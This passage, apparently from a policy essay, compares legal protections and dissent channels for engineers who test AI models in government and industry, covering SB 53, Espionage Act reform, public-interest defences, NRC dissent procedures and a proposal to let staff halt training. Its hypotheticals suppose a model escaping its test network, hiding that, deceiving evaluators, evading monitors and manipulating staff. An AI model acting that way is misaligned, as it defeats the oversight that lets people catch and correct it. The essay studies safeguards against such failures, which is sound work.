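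She may still have protection if the company does not have to report. The definition of "catastrophic risk" contains no exception for tests, so she can warn that the model might evade its developer's control. She would need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could reach the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. She might have that if a computer maintenance model ran a power grid, but almost certainly not if it ran one hospital's appointment system. It would be easier for her if the company's published safety framework said that no model caught deceiving its evaluators would receive wider permissions, because she could then report the broken promise.

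*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies further gaps. An employee needs only good faith to use the company's anonymous channel, but she needs reasonable cause, a higher standard, to be protected from retaliation. If colleagues worked out that she had sent an honest but poorly supported warning, SB 53 might not protect her. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. The state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its plans, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

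Her job offers a faster safeguard than some of the others. According to FindLaw, she can ask a judge for a temporary order while her case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other safety employees from speaking up. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a large developer, but a lawsuit could cost the company much more.

### Whether government secrecy silences staff more

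People who oppose a single government AI project often argue that it would silence safety staff more than companies do. Criminal law is the strongest evidence for this. If the California employee told a reporter, "Our model left its test network and hid it," she could lose her job and face a lawsuit. If the NSA civilian said the same about a classified system, prosecutors could also charge her under the Espionage Act.

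Compartments also make it harder for cleared workers to find out whether they are right. The California employee can probably ask colleagues whether another model has done the same thing, and she can read outside research without a security office asking why. The NSA civilian often cannot ask, and she could lose her clearance without a court reviewing the reasons.

The counterargument is that government employees have more officials to tell. The NSA civilian can go to an inspector general who can demand the logs, and then to committees with power over her agency's budget. In a state without a law like California's, a company employee may have no one she can tell, with legal protection, about a danger that breaks no rule. Even in California, the officials she tells may be unable to act on her warning. In most states a company can also dismiss her for any reason the law does not forbid.

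The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show that a company can fire researchers with little explanation. Tomek Korbak says he received no written reason. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes he was fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, which OpenAI denies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that the researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. A federal agency must normally give permanent employees written reasons and a chance to reply before dismissing them, though officials skipped the equivalent step when they revoked Mark Zaid's clearance.

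The number of public protests is poor evidence for either side. Many AI company employees have objected publicly since 2024 and almost no cleared AI staff have, but cleared staff who dissent lawfully do so in private. A hundred of them might have persuaded their managers to delay a deployment, or lost their jobs for trying, without outsiders knowing.

The five cases also differ as much within government as between government and industry, though both sides of the argument treat government as one employer. At an Energy Department laboratory, the evaluator could refuse dangerous work and take a reprisal case to an administrative judge, but at the NSA she could do neither. If a president created a central AI project, much of what its safety staff could do would depend on where in government it was placed. Staff in an intelligence agency would have the weakest job protection the government offers.

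Critics of a government project are right on the narrower question of warning the public, and speed makes their point more important. Publicity brought quick reversals over the air marshals' missions and OpenAI's exit terms, but neither case involved classified information. The NSA civilian cannot lawfully create that kind of pressure before the model goes live.

How much this matters depends on what her superiors already know. If they have not noticed that the model hid its actions, one conversation with a senior official could stop the plan, and she would probably be no worse off than the company employee. If they know and have accepted the risk, she can complain to an inspector general but must keep the finding secret while the model is deployed. The company employee could at least resign and tell the public what she saw, at the risk of a lawsuit.

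## Proposals for a public-interest defence and for internal dissent channels

Reformers have proposed two remedies for an NSA employee whose superiors have knowingly accepted a danger. A public-interest defence would let someone charged with disclosing secrets argue that the disclosure did the public more good than harm. A stronger dissent channel, an official internal route for disagreeing with a decision, would require someone inside the program to respond to her before she considered going to the press.

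### The case for a defence and its critics

Supporters of a defence generally rely on four claims:

- Only insiders hold the evidence.
- The people they complain about can block the official channels.
- The public bears the risk.
- A limited disclosure can do more good than harm.

*A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014), written after Edward Snowden's leaks, argues that security agencies make the same kinds of mistakes as other large organisations. Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to correct because outsiders cannot point them out. An insider can point them out, and in a classified AI program she may be the only person both able and willing to do so.

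Need-to-know rules leave most insiders with only part of the evidence, so an engineer might leak an alarming log that another team had already explained. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that readers cannot easily check whether a leak is misleading, because the documents that would put it in context are still secret. Missing context matters little for a log showing that a model entered a forbidden network, but it matters more for an engineer's belief that the whole program is reckless, because whether she is right may depend on intelligence about rival states that she has never seen.

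Benkler's main evidence that officials can block the proper channels is the warrantless surveillance program that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until early 2006 the White House let only the chief judge of the secret surveillance court know about it. Justice Department lawyers objected internally, but the program continued for about three more years and ended in early 2007, after The New York Times exposed it. Benkler admits that the timing doesn't prove the newspaper caused the change. Employees also have reason to doubt the channels. In 2010 the Federation of American Scientists quoted a Merit Systems Protection Board finding that most employees who said they had disclosed wrongdoing or filed a grievance believed they had suffered for it. The finding was not specific to classified work.

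Blocked internal channels are a reason to repair those channels as well as a reason for a public-interest defence. One reply is to offer the defence only to people who have tried the channels or can show that trying would have been pointless. Thoelecke (2026) recommends this condition in *The Public Interest Defense*.

Sagar's most important objection concerns the public's right to know about risks it bears. He argues that voters in a democracy choose, and can remove, the people who decide what to keep secret, but nobody elected the official who overrides their decision. Thoelecke answers that a jury of citizens should judge whether the official was right. This would give the public a say, but only after the secret had been disclosed.

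I think the strength of Sagar's objection depends on what elected officials already know. An engineer who leaks is overruling the intelligence committees if they have heard the warning and accepted the risk. If they have not heard it, telling them would respect their authority and do less damage than telling a newspaper. A defence is easiest to justify when the engineer tried to reach the committees and someone stopped her, as Tulsi Gabbard's office arguably did to the employee who complained about her. Sagar accepts that leaks can sometimes be justified, if the evidence of wrongdoing is strong and the official discloses no more than necessary.

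People who argue that disclosure can do more good than harm usually cite Snowden's leaks. Benkler reports that members of Congress introduced nineteen reform bills within six months of the leaks. Officials had claimed that NSA surveillance foiled 54 terrorist plots, but a Senate inquiry found that the telephone-records program had been decisive in at most one case. The leaks are a poor example of limited disclosure, though, because Snowden took a large cache of documents.

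An AI disclosure could be much smaller and still help a rival. If a foreign laboratory learns that a model can break into a certain kind of network, it knows the ability is achievable and perhaps worth copying. The engineer can leave out the model's name and the method, but she may not know which of the remaining details would be new to a foreign intelligence service.

Even careful people make mistakes, and a secret stays secret only if everyone who knows it keeps it. Suppose 200 people know about a failed test, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear about it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

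1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

When many people with clearances can each decide alone to disclose a secret, the chance that at least one of them does so mistakenly rises with their number. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In practice, the chance would be lower than if each person judged independently, because colleagues share information and tend to make the same mistakes. The threat of prison also lowers it, and a public-interest defence would remove some of that threat.

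Benkler regards the unpredictability of leaks as useful. He compares a leak of conscience to an electric fuse, which blows when the system puts too much strain on someone who knows about a problem but has no authority to fix it. Officials who cannot predict which employee will object have a reason to avoid programs they could not defend in public. This deterrent works best against deliberate abuse and does less to prevent an accident that no manager expects.

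### Benkler's proposed test

Benkler would model the new defence on necessity. A defendant would have to show that:

- the conduct she exposed could reasonably be seen as illegal, or as systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance
- she took reasonable steps to limit the harm
- she used a channel reasonably likely to bring the information to the public

According to Thoelecke, the government could then defeat the defence only by proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the benefits the defendant could reasonably have expected. For some subjects, including surveillance, human-rights violations and decisions that threaten many lives, the court would presume the defendant's belief was reasonable.

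Benkler's test concerns what the government did and gives little weight to the leaker's motives. It would not have protected Samuel Morison, because the satellite photographs he leaked, which showed a Soviet ship, exposed no American wrongdoing. Nor would it have protected Lawrence Franklin, the Pentagon official in the *Rosen* case, because he passed information to lobbyists and not to the public. Journalists could also use the defence. It would apply to every charge arising from the same leak, so prosecutors could not avoid it by charging theft instead. Benkler compared his test with 22 past cases and found that it mostly matched their outcomes.

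An engineer who leaked that her managers had deployed a model after learning that it evaded its monitors would have a good argument that she had exposed systemic error. She probably would not have that argument if she leaked a fault that nobody had reported to the managers. The test would also encourage her to describe the failure and withhold the method.

Two features of the test suit AI badly. It requires disclosure through a public channel, which would exclude an engineer who quietly warned a researcher at an allied government's AI institute, even though that could be safer than a newspaper article and more likely to get the problem fixed. It also requires the government to prove "imminent" harm. A rival that learns about an AI capability may save several months of research, which is serious but hard to prove imminent, so a court applying the test literally might excuse a disclosure that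 helped the rival considerably.

Thoelecke describes two more modest alternatives. Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor at Northwestern, would have judges weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harms instead of deferring to the government's account of those harms. The second would leave the conviction in place but require the judge to consider at sentencing whether officials had properly classified the information, what other options the leaker had and whether reform followed. This would do little to change an engineer's decision, since the engineer would still expect prison, but the sentence would depend less on the individual judge.

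### Bills in Congress

Reform bills in Congress have offered more to journalists than to officials. In 2022 Democrats Ro Khanna and Ron Wyden and Republican Thomas Massie reintroduced the Espionage Act Reform Act, which would have required prosecutors to prove a specific intent to harm national security or help a foreign government. But the bill excluded people who held clearances and had signed nondisclosure agreements from this protection, so every tester of a classified AI model would have remained exposed to the existing law. Thoelecke notes that even this version made no progress.

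In 2020 Gabbard, then a member of the House, sponsored a bill to let defendants testify about why they had disclosed information. In 2022 Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed a public-interest defence as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal became law. Party interests are part of the difficulty, since a defence that protected leakers under one president would also protect leakers under the next.

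### Canada and Britain

Canada's secrecy law, renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024, includes a public-interest defence in section 15. It applies to people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence staff, who reveal operational secrets. The defendant must show that she meant to expose an offence that someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. She must also show that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. The judge considers how serious the offence was, what harm the disclosure risked and whether she revealed more than necessary.

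To raise the public-interest defence, a person must normally have reported the matter first to the head of her department or the deputy attorney general, and then to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, and had no response from either within a reasonable time. She can skip these steps if the disclosure is necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

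That exception appears to cover an engineer with a week to stop a dangerous deployment, but it only excuses her from reporting internally first. She must still be exposing an offence, so she would have no defence if the deployment were lawful but reckless, however many lives she thought were at stake. Canadian law thus has the same gap as American rules that protect only reports of violations. No defendant appears to have been acquitted under section 15, so its practical value is uncertain.

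In 1985 a British jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The jury did so even though the judge had largely rejected Ponting's argument that he acted in the interests of the state. The Official Secrets Act of 1989 removed the legal wording he had relied on.

David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, was prosecuted under the new Act for giving documents to a newspaper in 1997. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had no public-interest defence. The judges considered this compatible with freedom of expression because he could have asked for permission to disclose and challenged a refusal in court. Like the official procedures in the United States, this alternative is less practical in an emergency than it appears. Shayler received a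 six-month sentence.

In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence for anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including journalists. Defendants would have to prove that both the disclosure and the way they made it were in the public interest. The commission also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns from public servants, which would give most of them less reason to leak. Parliament replaced Britain's older spying laws in 2023 but left the 1989 Act in place.

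### The European Union and China

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. An engineer at a Paris company who reports that her employer skipped a required risk assessment can rely on the directive, but an engineer in the French defence ministry who makes a similar report generally cannot. The directive leaves national security and the protection of classified information to the member states, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same model to a hospital and to an intelligence service, EU law would treat warnings about the two uses differently.

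The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, sometimes provides more protection. In 2013 it ruled that Romania had violated the freedom of expression of Constantin Bucur, an intelligence officer convicted for telling a press conference about illegal wiretapping. The court considered whether he had an effective way to report it internally and whether the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm to the service. But the ruling came long after his disclosure, and an engineer could not count on a court reaching the same view of a technical danger that involved no lawbreaking.

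China's Law on Guarding State Secrets offers no comparable defence. It covers science and technology as well as national defence and diplomacy. A 2024 revision also required agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. Staff who leave secret posts face temporary restrictions on travel and employment. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence.

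China also provides a strong example of a useful warning. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases of the respiratory disease SARS than officials admitted. Within weeks the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and began to report cases openly. The authorities detained Jiang the next year, after he asked the country's leaders to reassess the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. His first disclosure probably saved lives, but he had no legal defence to encourage him and could not have expected a court to weigh those lives against the secrecy rules.

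The difference between countries would matter if rival states agreed to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways to check compliance. These would be narrow and non-public, so an engineer would report a violation without publishing anything. The paper describes such programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work against a government whose staff stay loyal. Each country would also have to change its secrecy law so that reporting to the agreed body was not a crime. China's present law could treat such a report as passing secrets abroad, and the American Espionage Act might have a similar effect.

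### Recording dissent and resolving it

Many engineers would prefer not to depend on a jury. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from channels that try to resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, mostly just reports it. Diplomats can send senior officials a message criticising a policy and expect a reply, but nobody has to re-examine the decision. In 2017 about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. His press secretary responded that they should accept the program or leave, and the policy went ahead.

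A reporting channel is reasonable when the dispute is about values, because elected leaders are entitled to choose. But whether a model can disable its own activity log is a factual question that someone can investigate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a channel designed to do that. Its Differing Professional Opinion procedure lets employees and contractors challenge an established technical, legal or policy position. (A separate procedure covers positions still in draft.) The version issued by the NRC (2023) worked as follows:

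1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first. If that fails, she files a form setting out the agency's position, her own, the safety consequences and possible alternatives. She may propose panel members.
2. If she wants confidentiality, a manager or the program's manager files the form as her surrogate and carries messages between her and the panel.
3. The program's manager screens the form within ten business days and may first arrange a meeting to settle the matter informally.
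4. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people with relevant expertise, including one from her list if she gave one. The chair must not be her supervisor, and members should not have helped to form the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, examines records and interviews people. It should report within 75 business days and ignore her possible motives.
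6. The head of the responsible office, or a deputy, makes a decision within 30 business days and explains the reasons to her.
7. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. A contractor cannot.

The process was meant to take 135 business days, about six months, and an appeal another 77. The panel only advises, and the office whose position she is challenging makes the decision. She must carry out her assigned work in the meantime, and afterwards even if she still disagrees. She has less protection than an Energy Department laboratory scientist who refuses dangerous work.

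In 2008 a dissenter used the procedure to challenge how the NRC was closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris from a broken pipe could clog a reactor's emergency cooling system. Records listed by the NRC show that it accepted the dissent on 6 October, the day of filing. Four weeks later Eric Leeds, who headed the office that regulates reactors, appointed three people to examine it (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). Documents released by the NRC (2010) show that by July 2009 the case was on appeal and Leeds had submitted his views on it. The dissenter got a review and a second hearing, but the process took more than nine months.

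Panel outcomes vary. One panel considered a dispute over letting the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run with a broken emergency generator. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, complains that managers chose three of the panel's members and the dissenter only one, and that a majority sided with management. The group's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a panel that agreed with a dissenter about the Cooper plant in Nebraska. He thought the NRC had been too strict because it cited the plant's owner for breaking requirements that did not exist. An AI program should also expect dissents from engineers who consider a safety check useless.

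The NRC has since cut the time sharply, to a target of 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, refuses to reopen questions it has already answered and frees reviewers from other work. Congress and President Trump had pressed it to work faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop at which former commissioners and staff discussed improving the procedure. Two trials of the related procedure for draft positions averaged 7.5 business days, which is encouraging, but there were only two and the full procedure is more demanding.

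A faster review would help an AI tester more than it would help most reactor engineers, because models change quickly. But even the shortest target is longer than the week before deployment in the earlier hypothetical. Ranking concerns by importance could also fail in a young field. The NRC has decades of experience judging which reactor faults are serious, whereas an AI manager might dismiss the first sign of a model deceiving its monitors as a minor bug.

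### Hastings-Woodhouse's design for an AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt the NRC's procedure to a government AGI project. Panel members could come from an internal audit team outside the dissenter's chain of command. Contractors could use the procedure, dissenters could appeal, and a surrogate could speak for anyone who wanted to remain anonymous. A surrogate would be valuable but might not conceal the dissenter's identity. If only six people had seen a test result, managers could probably guess which of them had objected to it, and the NRC warns its own staff that it may not always be able to protect their anonymity.

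She also notes that the Office of Special Counsel has called legal protection for people who use dissent channels "untested". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has recommended that Congress write such channels into the Whistleblower Protection Act. Without that change, a program could punish an engineer for using its own dissent channel, and she would have to argue in court that her memo met the law's definition of danger.

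Her boldest proposal is to let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. The staff member would call a designated person, who would carry out the halt without anyone else's approval. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the staff member would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with an independent board. The board would also have to approve progress at fixed checkpoints, such as before a model gained access to new systems.

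Other industries offer precedents for internal dissent. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line when something looks wrong, and airlines reduced accidents partly by training junior crew to challenge captains.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy, or an employee who opposes AGI, could sabotage training by repeatedly halting it while claiming to be worried about safety. She suggests a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the risk teams would have to answer quickly. She prefers to let staff halt training immediately because nobody can yet rule out a loss of control that develops within hours.

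One mistaken halt causes little delay. An hour's pause would lengthen a 90-day training run by about 0.05%, although restarting thousands of computers may take longer than stopping them. A saboteur would need to call many halts to cause a serious delay, and the project could require a second person to approve any further halts by an employee who has called an unfounded one. Security officers must not treat a single halt as evidence of disloyalty, though, because that would deter loyal employees from calling one.

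The government's current programs mostly use models that companies have already trained, so authority over training would accomplish little. The equivalent would be a right to suspend a test or delay a deployment. This would help the evaluator who has a week to act much more than any complaint procedure, because her objection would take effect before anyone had ruled on it. It would also give junior staff real power, and an agency relying on a model during a military operation would have good reason to require a commander's approval for any suspension.

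### What thirty whistleblowers did

Any channel has to appeal to the people it is meant for. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined how whistleblowers behave, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 facts about the person, the wrongdoing and the outcome, and gave a range where they could not establish a fact.

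| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge as one motive | At least 33% |
| First report made inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report made outside it | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. Most still made a first report within a year of discovering the problem. The shift from internal to external reporting matters most in secret programs, where going outside after an ignored complaint may be a crime. An agency that ignores internal warnings may therefore turn loyal employees into leakers, a practical argument for dissent channels that even an official hostile to whistleblowers could accept.

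These figures cover only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Retaliation helps to make a case famous, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower. Even if the sample were representative, a figure of 60% based on 30 cases would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. Beri and Baker acknowledge these weaknesses and point out that a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found mainly moral motives.

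Six of the cases come from intelligence work, and the NSA appears three times, so the study has some relevance to classified work. But it cannot include a tester whose inspector general quietly fixed the problem, or one who gave up and said nothing.

Some of Beri and Baker's recommendations would transfer poorly. They favour paying whistleblowers at least the 10–30% share of penalties that American financial regulators pay. A government agency that runs an unsafe model usually pays no fine, so there would be nothing to share. A fixed award might work, though it could tempt staff to exaggerate uncertain test results. Anonymous reporting would help more, though in a small program the source could be easy to identify, as with a surrogate. Two of the four people in the sample who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it.

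Their proposal for an advice service fits secret programs better. Whistleblowers are often under severe stress, and an engineer who finds something strange in a log may not know whether it is a danger, a violation or neither, so she needs advice before choosing a channel. In a classified program, the adviser would need a clearance, access to her compartment and independence from her managers, and the government would have to grant all three before she had anything to report.
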